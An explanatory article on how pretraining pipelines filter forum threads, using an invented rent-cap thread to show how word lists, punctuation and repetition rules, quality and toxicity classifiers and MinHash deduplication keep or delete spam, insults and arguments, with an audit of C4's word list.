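# Filtering spam and hostile forum text out of language model training data

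## Why forum pages are hard to filter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Developers build such a model in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, developers train the model to predict tokens in a very large body of text, called a corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering a user. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Developers filter web text as they prepare for pretraining.

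Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive's size at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, collected since 2008, with another 3 to 5 billion pages added each month. Developers usually delete most of this before training, using programs that test one document at a time. A document is the text taken from one web address. On a news site it tends to be one article by one writer, but on a forum it is usually one page of a thread, which may mix sensible posts, abuse and spam from twenty people.

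Much of the difficulty with forums comes from this mismatch. People write posts, and most filters keep or delete pages.

### From the raw crawl to a training corpus

The steps usually run in roughly this order. A text extractor strips out menus, code and layout, leaving the words. A language check drops pages that do not appear to be in the wanted language. An address blocklist drops everything from certain sites. Heuristic rules, which are fixed tests of surface form such as length, punctuation or repetition, drop more. Deduplication then removes exact and near copies. Last come classifiers, small models that score each document. A quality classifier scores its likeness to examples that the developers chose as good, and a toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find it rude, hateful or obscene. Some developers skip steps or change the order. For example, a blocklist can run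 before extraction because it needs only the address.

Albalak and colleagues describe all filtering methods as having two parts. A utility function gives the text a number, such as the estimated likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then acts on that number, for instance by keeping everything above 0.9. They also distinguish methods that keep or drop a whole item from methods that edit it by cutting out lines or chunks. The choice between deleting and editing matters a great deal for a forum thread, though it often makes little difference for an article by a single writer.

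Filtering deletes most of the text in a web crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the published code of DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open recipe, to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. On its own, the English check left 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetition left 45.3%, and a rule that a page must contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", left 50.4%. The whole heuristic stage, which combines these rules with others, left 13%. Deduplication and a quality classifier then deleted about five-sixths of the remaining text, leaving 2.1% of the original tokens. The proportions were similar in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), where heuristic rules and deduplication cut 1.6 trillion raw tokens to 200 billion before any selection for quality.

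Forum text makes up a substantial part of what goes into these filters. Linguists sort texts by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or discussion. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts by register for the English part of HPLT v2, a web corpus drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Interactive discussion, the paper's label for forums, comes to about 314 billion tokens, about three times as much as how-to text (100 billion) and more than three-quarters as much as news (404 billion). The corpus's builders had deduplicated this version but not cleaned it further, so the figure is closer to what people have put on the web than to what a developer would keep.

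It is also approximate, because a classifier assigned the labels and a document can carry more than one of them or none. The category's boundary is unclear too. Wettig and colleagues first tried to separate discussion forums from the comment sections under articles, but merged the two because the language models they used for labelling gave such uncertain predictions when choosing between them.

### Spam, hostility and low polish

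Complaints about bad forum text run together three different faults. Spam is repeated or commercial text written with no particular reader in mind. Hostility means insults, slurs and threats. Low polish means slang, fragments, misspelling and missing punctuation. Any of them can occur without the others, as in these invented posts from a thread about rent caps:

| Post | Spam | Hostile | Low polish | Gives a reason |
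|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find your dream apartment today! Our trusted agents have the best apartment deals in town." | yes | no | no | no |
| "You are a parasite, and I hope your landlord throws you out." | no | yes | no | no |
| "idk rents by the station dropped once the towers opened so building more kinda works" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "You are an idiot. A cap helps tenants who already have a lease and hurts everyone still looking, because owners stop letting." | no | yes | no | yes |

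Of the four posts, the advertisement is the most polite and the best punctuated. The third post is the only one that describes something its writer saw happen, but it is also the one that a filter based on punctuation is most likely to classify as junk.

The last post is the hard case because its argument would still be complete without the first sentence. *Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022) uses this test to define incivility. A comment is uncivil if it has some feature of tone, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, that could be removed without changing the substance. Rossini distinguishes this from intolerance, which is speech that derogates or silences groups of people, attacks their rights or encourages violence against them. The problem with intolerant speech is its substance, so changing the tone would not fix it. One of Rossini's examples is the view that people on welfare should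 not have the vote, which is intolerant even when expressed courteously.

In the comments that Rossini had coders read, only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. A filter based on rude words is therefore a poor way to find intolerant speech, the kind most people would be happiest to see removed.

### How often hostility and argument share a page

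The share of comments that are hostile varies widely with the forum and the definition of hostility, but it is small in most places. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, used Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective API, to score about 500 million comments from eight platforms, including Usenet, Reddit and YouTube. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The toxic share ranged from 1% in Reddit's science discussions to 19% in news and politics on Voat, an unmoderated site, and was mostly below 10%. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020), in *WAC*, report an abuse rate of around 1% on the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors argue about articles. They add that a single talk page generally holds several conversations at once.

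Even a small share of toxic comments can affect a large share of pages. If 7% of comments are toxic, as on YouTube news, and they fall at random, the chance that a page of twenty comments contains at least one is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. At Reddit science's 1%, it is about 18%. Toxic comments do not really fall at random, and the more they cluster in certain threads, the more these figures overstate the chance. But the clustering has limits, since Avalle and colleagues found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment and that extremely toxic users were very rare. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) likewise argues that much incivility comes from ordinary, well-meaning people in heated conversations, and that habitual bad actors are generally a minority. A developer therefore cannot expect to get rid of hostility by removing the few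 worst threads or accounts.

On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, users post an opinion and others try to change their mind. Moderators delete comments that are rude or hostile to another user, and the rule, as Chang and colleagues quote it, applies even if the rest of the comment is solid. A corpus filter works in much the same way when it removes a whole page because part of it is hostile.

For *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) obtained a complete Reddit forum, including deleted comments, with Reddit's cooperation. It contained about 2 million posts under 32,000 opening posts. Moderators had marked 3,866 of the posts, or 0.2%, as personal attacks. Most of the affected threads contained only one attack, and in 48.6% of those threads it was the last comment. About 66% of the attackers had not posted in the thread before. Another 11% had also written at least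 one ordinary argument there, and one person had written 57 before making an attack.

Page-level deletion, which removes any discussion containing an attack, could delete up to 12% of the discussions to remove one post in five hundred. An opening post drew about 60 posts on average, so 12% of the discussions would have contained an attack if every attack had fallen under a different opening post. The true loss would be lower, since a few discussions, on subjects such as religion, gender and US politics, drew more than 50 attacks each. The attacks would also be hard to find by vocabulary. When Habernal and colleagues had crowd workers mark the offending words, vulgar insults accounted for 31.3% of the cases. Some of the others, such as "Reading comprehension is your friend", contained no rude words.

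The same opening post can also lead to both civil and hostile exchanges. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) assembles 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations by pairing branches in which moderators removed a hostile comment with branches under the same post in which they did not. A page showing the whole discussion would contain both. Because the conversations were deliberately selected to form pairs, the dataset shows that thousands of examples exist but not how common they are.

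All the ChangeMyView evidence requires caution because researchers worked from moderators' records or recovered comments that moderators had deleted. A crawler that arrives after the moderators will find a cleaner page. ChangeMyView is also unusually strict. A forum without moderators probably has more insults, and they would reach Common Crawl intact.

Hostility and reasons also turn up together within single comments, and several studies find that uncivil people argue at least as much as civil ones. Rossini's coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news, from Facebook and news sites, and classed 37.8% as uncivil. The odds of finding either incivility or a justified opinion were about 61% higher when the other was present, after controlling for topic and platform. Uncivil comments were also more common where people disagreed, which is where one would expect to find arguments.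 A second Rossini paper, *More Than Just Shouting?* (2021), reports that much of the vitriol was aimed at politicians and came with justified opinions. *Online and uncivil?* (2014), on comments at newspaper websites, found uncivil commenters no less likely than civil ones to use evidence for their claims.

*TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,352 posts from Truth Social, the American platform associated with Donald Trump. A language model labeled whether each post contained an argument, meaning a claim with at least one supporting premise, and an automatic classifier scored the post's toxicity. The odds that a post contained an argument were 5.02 times as high at the top of the toxicity scale as at the bottom, with sentiment, length, audience and other features held constant.

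That result may not hold for angry people in general. The posts without arguments on Truth Social are often prayers and blessings, which have almost no toxicity, so the argumentative posts seem more toxic by comparison. The collection was also political and left out posts with fewer than three replies, and the labelling model agreed with human annotators only about 82% of the time. More important for filtering, both this study and Rossini's counted attempts at justification without judging whether the reasons were good. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that deleting hostile comments also deletes many arguments, but it gives little indication of how many of those arguments are worth keeping.

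### What researchers measure

How a developer handles such pages could affect the finished model's knowledge, bias and character. Knowledge means the facts and skills the model picks up, which researchers usually measure with multiple-choice tests. Bias covers both whose language and views the corpus leaves out and whether the model treats groups of people differently. Character means the stable traits the model shows across conversations, such as hostility, agreeableness or political leaning. A filter may improve one of these and damage another, so good results on knowledge tests are not enough to judge it.

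Researchers study these effects mainly through audits and ablations. In an audit, they inspect a corpus, or the text that a filter removed from it, without training a model. Audits take comparatively little computing, so researchers can cover a great deal of text and find out which pages were removed and sometimes whose they were. To find out whether the loss affected a model, they need an ablation, in which they train models that are alike except for one choice and compare the results. *Organize the Web* includes both. Wettig and colleagues first audit a 200-billion-token corpus, labeling its text by topic and format, and then train models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on different mixtures of those categories.

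Ablations are the stronger evidence about cause, but they detect only what their tests measure. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register, and they point out that their tests were bound to disadvantage the model trained on song lyrics because none of them measures poetic ability. Similarly, if forum text mainly helps a model learn to follow a disagreement, a test made up of science exam questions may well miss that benefit.

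Cost also limits most ablations to models far smaller than commercial ones, and results can change with model size. Mohri and colleagues trained models on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample still gave worse results than four of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training, which meant many passes over the same text. At 330 million parameters and above, it gave better results than all five, given enough training. The study mainly measured how well the models predicted three collections of fairly clean text, which leaves open how the unfiltered pages affected bias or character.

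## How each filter decides what to do with a thread

The example here is an invented thread of 50 posts under the question "Should the city cap rents?". The posts are all on one page, so they form one document. Three posts are the same apartment advertisement. Four are plain insults, and two more are insults that include a reason. Eight are careful arguments of three paragraphs each. The other 33 are short replies, such as "Source?" or "same in my building". Ten of the short replies begin by quoting a whole paragraph from a careful post, and one regular signs five posts with "Renting since 2009 and still waiting for a working lift".

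| Part of the page | Posts | Lines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, pasted three times | 3 | 3 | 120 |
| Insults alone | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Insults with a reason | 2 | 2 | 120 |
| Careful arguments | 8 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Short replies | 33 | 33 | 270 |
| Paragraphs quoted in short replies | – | 10 | 500 |
| Signatures | – | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 81 | 2,300 |

The careful arguments are 16% of the posts but 52% of the words. Some filters count words and others count lines, so the same page can look mostly serious or mostly trivial.

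The address blocklist comes before any test of the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus that later developers often copied. The corpus's developers used a list of about 4.6 million addresses, nearly all of them adult sites, which matched 0.73% of the 832 million pages they tried it on. They checked the addresses with the most matches by hand and removed harmless sites, including blogging platforms, from the list. The blocklist would discard every thread from a forum on a wrongly listed site.

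The later filters then work on whatever text the extractor leaves. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM-Baseline recipe, compared three text versions of the same web pages. The plain text that Common Crawl supplies averaged 2,824 tokens a page, compared with 1,329 for text extracted with resiliparse and 1,179 with trafilatura. Much of the difference was menus and notices. The table above assumes that the extractor removed every username, date and button from the thread, which real extractors do not always do.

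### Word lists

The best-known word list is the one Google researchers used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which they made from the Common Crawl text of April 2019. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, removed any page containing any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It includes slurs, but also "porn" and "sex".

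Suppose one of the careful posts points out that housing law already forbids landlords from refusing a tenant because of race or sex. C4 drops all 50 posts because the word "sex" is on its list. If the writer had used "gender" instead, the whole page would have passed the filter, including insults like "You are a parasite, and I hope your landlord throws you out", because they contain no listed word.

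The longer the thread, the greater this risk, for the same reason that a small share of toxic comments can affect many pages. If each of n posts independently has a chance p of containing a listed word, the filter drops the thread with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2%, the chance that a thread is dropped is 18% for 10 posts, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. It passes one half at 35 posts. On a rougher forum, even short threads are unlikely to survive the filter. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), a study of the politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that 33% of posts scored above 0.5 for profanity on Google's Perspective API. That test differs from a word list, but if p were one third, a thread of 10 posts would be dropped 98% of the time.

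Independence is only an approximation, because listed words cluster in certain threads, as toxic comments do. People answer swearing with swearing, quote each other and use more listed words on some subjects than on others. If half of all threads had a p of 4% and the other half had a p of 0, the average p would still be 2%, but the filter would drop 44% of 50-post threads instead of 64%.

Post length also affects p. If every word carried the same small risk, the eight careful arguments would account for about half of the thread's total risk, because they contain about half of its words.

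Page layout can affect removal as much as vocabulary does. If the forum showed 10 posts per page, the same thread would be split into five documents, each with an 18% chance of removal. The expected loss would fall from 64% of the posts to 18%.

Developers disagree about whether to use such lists. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) applied C4's list as one of the filters in its experiments. DeepMind avoided manual word lists for its Gopher language model because of evidence that they disproportionately remove harmless text associated with minority groups. It used Google's SafeSearch filter for explicit content instead, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). *FLUX* (2026), a filtering pipeline, has a bad-words filter in two of the four configurations it compares but not in the final one.

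### Rules about punctuation, length and repetition

C4's other rules mostly edit a page instead of deleting it. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They also removed lines containing the word "Javascript", which usually came from warnings to switch it on. A few rules deleted the whole page if it had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which the researchers took as a sign of computer code. On a programming forum, one reply with a code sample could therefore cause the whole thread to be deleted.

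Suppose that 18 of the 33 short replies in the rent thread have no closing punctuation and another 5, such as "Source?", are too short. The filter removes these 23 replies and the five signatures. One of the 18 is the post from the previous section that began "idk rents by the station dropped", which reported something its writer had seen. The filter may keep the replies to "Source?" even though it has removed the question. It keeps the advertisement, which is properly punctuated, and also keeps the six insulting posts if they end with a full stop.

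C4 also kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once in the whole corpus. If each quoted paragraph and each advertisement is three sentences long, this removes the ten repeated paragraphs and at least two of the three advertisements. That leaves eight careful arguments, six insulting posts, ten short replies and at most one advertisement. Insulting posts rose from 12% of the thread to about 24% because the rules removed so many harmless one-liners.

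*Scaling Language Models* describes a different kind of rule, which either deletes a page or leaves it whole. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of its words must contain a letter, and it must include at least two of eight common English words. The filter removes a page if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, if more than 30% end with an ellipsis, or if it has more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. The rent thread passes all of these tests. A thread with one question and two short answers might fail for having too few words. A forum's index page might fail because the first line of each discussion often breaks off in an ellipsis.

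Gopher's repetition rules are a bigger danger to the thread. They include these limits:

| What the rule measures | The page goes if the share exceeds |
|---|---|
| Lines that duplicate another line | 30% |
| Characters in duplicate lines | 20% |
| Characters in repeated runs of 5 words | 15% |
| Characters in repeated runs of 10 words | 10% |

The thread has 16 repeated lines: ten quoted paragraphs, four repeats of the signature and two of the advertisement. They make up 20% of its 81 lines, which is within the limit for the number of duplicate lines. But they are long and contain 620 of the thread's 2,300 words, or 27%, counting only second and later copies and treating all words as equally long. This exceeds both the 20% limit for the share of text in duplicate lines and the limits for repeated runs, so Gopher's rules delete the thread.

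Most of that repetition comes from people quoting the posts they are answering. Without the quotations, the repeated text would be 120 words out of 1,800, or 7%, and the filter would keep the thread, along with its spam and insults. Two quoted paragraphs would bring the share to 12%, above the limit for runs of ten words. The rule was meant to catch copied junk, but it also catches the quoting that people do in careful forum debate.

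An imperfect extractor makes the repetition worse. If it left the line "Reply Report" under each post, 65 of 131 lines would be copies, well over the 30% limit. An extractor can also duplicate text itself. *DataComp-LM* prints one sample, from a page about when to use a dash, where trafilatura's output contains the same question twice.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, reworked both sets of rules for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They dropped C4's punctuation rule because it removed around 30% of all tokens. Their replacement deletes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. In the rent thread, 58 of 81 lines (72%) end in punctuation, so the page passes and the badly punctuated posts stay. They also delete pages on which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, which would remove a thread made up almost entirely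 of one-liners.

FineWeb limits characters in duplicate lines more strictly than Gopher does, but Penedo and colleagues give the limit as 10% in the main text and 1% in an appendix. The rent thread fails at both limits. Without its quotations, it would pass at 10% and fail at 1%, so which figure is right matters for many forum pages.

*FLUX* still uses Gopher's quality and repetition rules in 2026, along with a stage that cleans individual lines.

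### Quality classifiers

Developers often build their quality classifiers with fastText, a fast program from Facebook for classifying text. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. The program looks up a list of numbers for each word, and optionally for each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over the whole text and passes the average to a linear classifier, which gives a probability for each class.

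*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that the middle step adds nothing to accuracy that a plain linear classifier could not achieve. With two classes, good and ordinary, the calculation therefore comes down to one weight for each word or pair. A positive weight means that the feature is more typical of the good examples. If m is the average weight over the page, then

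score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and higher averages give scores closer to 1.

In a hypothetical example, words in the careful arguments and the quotations from them have an average weight of 0.5, those in the short replies and signatures −1, those in the insulting posts −2 and those in the advertisements −4. Without word pairs, the thread's average is about −0.12 and its score is 0.47. The careful arguments on their own would score 0.62. Removing the three advertisements, which are only 5% of the words, would raise the thread's score to 0.52. A little spam with strongly negative weights can thus lower the score of a page whose words are mostly good.

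Averaging also discards most of the text's order. A word pair such as "not true" preserves a little of it, but shuffling the 50 posts would hardly change the score. The classifier cannot detect whether a reply answers the post above it or whether an objection succeeds.

Which text the classifier scores highly depends on its training examples. DCLM's developers used 400,000, half positive and half negative. Of the positive examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training assistants. *DataComp-LM* reports that the other 100,000 were posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each post was joined to the answer with the highest karma, Reddit's tally of votes for and against. The post needed a score of at least 0, its best answer needed at least 5, and the page needed at least three comments.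 If answers tied, the developers used the longest. The negative examples were random pages from a web corpus already filtered by heuristic rules.

The developers then scored every page and kept the top 10%, so whether the rent thread stays in depends on how its score compares with the other pages' scores.

The classifier therefore favors forum writing that poses a clear question and follows it with one popular explanation. The developers discarded the rest of each Reddit discussion, including corrections to the winning answer and arguments about it. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the positive examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book. The rent thread opens with a question, but eight people then disagree. *DataComp-LM*'s main comparisons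 use OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive together, so they cannot show how much of the classifier's preference comes from the forum.

Some evidence suggests that format can outweigh substance in a classifier's score. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and inspected outliers. Many texts with a score near 0% were well formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text without a question-and-answer form as low quality. Because the paper inspected only outliers, it doesn't show how often this mistake happens.

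Other work has also used DCLM's choice of examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier and a second one trained partly on pages that a language model had marked as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried a classifier based on the same pairing of OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive, and another whose positive examples were the highest-scoring pages of its own corpus.

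FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, selected using a score for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. The smaller model converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates a score from the embedding. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose rounded score is at least 3. On held-out pages, the smaller model's decisions about which pages to keep agreed fairly well with Llama's, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82%.

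Llama's instructions described a scale on which points add up:

- One point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- A second for material that touches on education but may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
- A third for a coherent text that introduces concepts relevant to a school curriculum.
- A fourth for something like a textbook chapter, at grade-school level.
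- A fifth for outstanding teaching material with nothing irrelevant or complex in it.

On a plain reading of this scale, the rent thread deserves 2 points because it has information about housing but is disorganised. The filter would delete it even without the insults. If an editor turned the eight careful posts into a short article on price controls, much the same content might score a 3. DCLM's classifier has forum answers among its examples of good writing, while FineWeb-Edu's scale favours text that resembles a lesson.

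### Toxicity classifiers

Perspective API, the usual tool here, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave the conversation. The API also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and other features.

Every score is an estimated probability. A question on GitHub quotes the official explanation that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains a score of 0.6 in the same way. The model uses past ratings to predict how people would judge each new comment.

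A high score therefore does not mean severe harm. A crude but trivial insult can score higher than polite intolerance because nearly everyone will recognise the insult. A score of 0.8 also does not mean that 80% of the text is toxic.

A developer must choose a cutoff score. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that Perspective's documentation recommends cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. The researchers tried five cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.95, removing whole documents that scored above the cutoff each time.

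A thread can also be scored either by the average of its posts or by its worst post. Suppose the four plain insults each score 0.9, the two insulting arguments 0.8 and the other 44 posts 0.05. The average is 0.15, so a filter that uses the average keeps the thread even at the strictest recommended cutoff. A filter that uses the worst post deletes the thread at any cutoff below 0.9.

The two methods also respond differently to length. Under the worst-passage method, a longer thread is more likely to fail because each post is another chance to exceed the cutoff. The word-list formula applies again, with p now the chance that a post scores above the cutoff. In a long thread, the average settles near the forum's usual level and a few vicious posts barely move it, so averaging keeps more arguments but also keeps the abuse around them. If all other posts score 0.05, it takes 15 posts at 0.9 to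 push a 50-post thread above an average of 0.3.

Perspective can support either method. Google's *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*, a reference for programmers, lists scores for individual spans of a text and a summary score for the whole. A third method is to give the classifier an entire page, but the result may not equal the average score of the page's posts, because the classifier is meant for comments.

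*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tested this on a few documents by comparing Perspective's score for the whole text with its average score over pieces of 2,000 characters and over pieces of 5,000. Developers cut documents into samples before training, and the paper warns that a score given to the whole document beforehand will be inaccurate for samples of 2,000 tokens. In the rent thread, one sample might contain all six insulting posts and another none, but both would have the same score.

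*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) explains that Perspective's request limits ruled out scoring the billions of pages in an entire crawl. The researchers instead trained their own classifier on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's public datasets and checked how closely its scores tracked Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. Even so, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data. New work will need substitutes, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

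### Deduplication

Deduplication compares pages with each other, so a thread's fate depends on what else is in the corpus. The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues broke each page into all its runs of five consecutive words. If A and B are the sets of runs from two pages, their similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs the pages share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Identical pages have a similarity of 1, and pages with no run in common have 0.

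Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so developers estimate s with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each five-word run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the program keeps only the lowest number from each page. Two pages have the same lowest number exactly when the run with the lowest number across both pages occurs in each of them. Every run is equally likely to be that one, so the chance of a match is s.

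One such comparison says little, so the program repeats it with many hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. Two pages count as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability sʳ and fails to agree with probability 1 − sʳ. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10 and the chance of a match is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or 77%. RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20, which costs far more computing but separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply:

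| Similarity s | Match, FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | Match, RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Forums often publish the same thread at several addresses, for example in a printable version. Suppose the crawler saved the rent thread at one address, then saved it at another some days later, after its text had grown by a fifth. The similarity between the copies is 1/1.2, or 0.83, and FineWeb's settings identify such a pair as duplicates 97.5% of the time. FineWeb keeps one copy at random, so in half of those cases it keeps the older copy and loses the new posts.

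Quotation can make different pages look like copies. Some forums give each reply its own page, with the post it answers quoted above it. If two people each answer the same 300-word post in 40 words of their own, their pages share 296 five-word runs out of 376, a similarity of 0.79, and FineWeb's settings match them about nine times in ten. A match removes one of the two answers, even if it contradicts the other. The risk is greatest for short answers. With 100-word answers, the similarity falls to 0.60 and the chance of a match to about one in five.

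FineWeb also groups duplicates in chains. If pages A and B each match page C, it puts all three in one group and keeps only one, even if A and B don't match each other. In a long discussion with many quotations, such a chain could connect pages that have little in common.

MinHash removes whole pages that are nearly alike, but it keeps an advertisement pasted into a thread as long as the posts around it are original. Suppose a second, unrelated thread of the same size contains the same advertisement and the same signature. The two pages share 42 runs out of about 3,300, a similarity of 0.013, so the chance of a match is effectively zero.

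A developer who wants to remove that advertisement needs a method that works on passages, such as C4's rule about three-sentence spans. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes another, which finds identical strings of text anywhere in the corpus. The paper also uses MinHash to compare whole documents, but counts a pair as duplicates only if their edit similarity is above 0.8, meaning that few changes would turn one text into the other. Passage methods remove advertisements and signatures, but they also remove quoted paragraphs, which may leave a reply without the words it was answering.

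For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, then switched to deduplicating each one separately because the resulting models did better. A thread that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb once for each snapshot that captured it.

### The thread after each filter

Each row applies one filter on its own to the original 50-post page, with the invented figures used above.

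| Filter | Result | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Deletes the page | Nothing | All 50 posts, because one careful argument contains the word "sex" |
| C4's line and repeated-passage rules | Edit the page | Careful arguments, all six insulting posts, ten short replies, at most one advertisement | 23 short replies, signatures, quoted paragraphs, at least two advertisements |
| Gopher's repetition rules | Delete the page | Nothing | All 50 posts, mainly because people quoted each other |
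| FineWeb's punctuation rule | Keeps the page | Everything, including unpunctuated replies and spam | Nothing |
| DCLM's quality classifier | Keeps the page only if it scores in the top 10% | All 50 posts or none | Probably everything, since a long dispute is unlike a question with one good answer |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Probably deletes the page, with a score of 2 | Nothing | All 50 posts, for lack of order and school content |
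| Toxicity score, averaged over posts, cutoff 0.5 | Keeps the page | Everything, including the six insulting posts | Nothing |
| Toxicity score of the worst post, cutoff 0.5 | Deletes the page | Nothing | All 50 posts, because of six |
| MinHash with FineWeb's settings | Keeps one copy of the page | The thread, with all three advertisements | Near-copies at other addresses, and any posts that only they contain |

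## Audits of word lists and toxicity classifiers

C4 is the best corpus for studying how a word list affects real pages, because researchers can compare versions made with and without the list. For the 2021 audit *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues published three versions: the English pages of the April 2019 crawl before any cleaning, the pages left after applying every rule but the word list, and the finished corpus.

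The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images. According to Shutterstock's *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A needless entry only makes a search user type a few more characters, but when the list is used to filter C4, that entry removes every page that contains the word.

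In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr reports a 2022 interview with one of C4's creators. None of the nine engineers on the team was responsible for the dataset, and they were reluctant to decide what counted as bad web content. Google would not have let them publish their own list either. The creator called the ready-made list "the best bad option". The team had half expected it to remove text by and about marginalised people, though they did not intend this.

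### The pages that C4's list removed

C4's other rules had already deleted 64% of the documents and 86% of the tokens. The table shows the word list's effect on the rest. The figures for removed pages and average length are calculated from the published corpus sizes.

| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
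| Kept | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average removed page was over three times as long as the average kept one. The length formula in the previous section predicts this pattern, since every extra post is another chance for a listed word to appear. Long threads are therefore more likely to be removed, and the invented rent thread, at 2,300 words, is more than five times as long as the average kept page.

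The corpus sizes cannot show how much of the difference comes from chance hits on long pages. Some of the pages that C4's developers wanted to remove, such as erotic stories, may also be long. The audit also gives no separate removal rate for forums.

The auditors used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, to see what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million removed pages fell outside the sexual clusters.

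Some of those 21 million pages were harmful. There were clusters of hate speech, and a cluster about gaming could easily include abusive threads. The clusters show that the list removed far more than pornography, but not how many of the other pages a careful reader would have kept.

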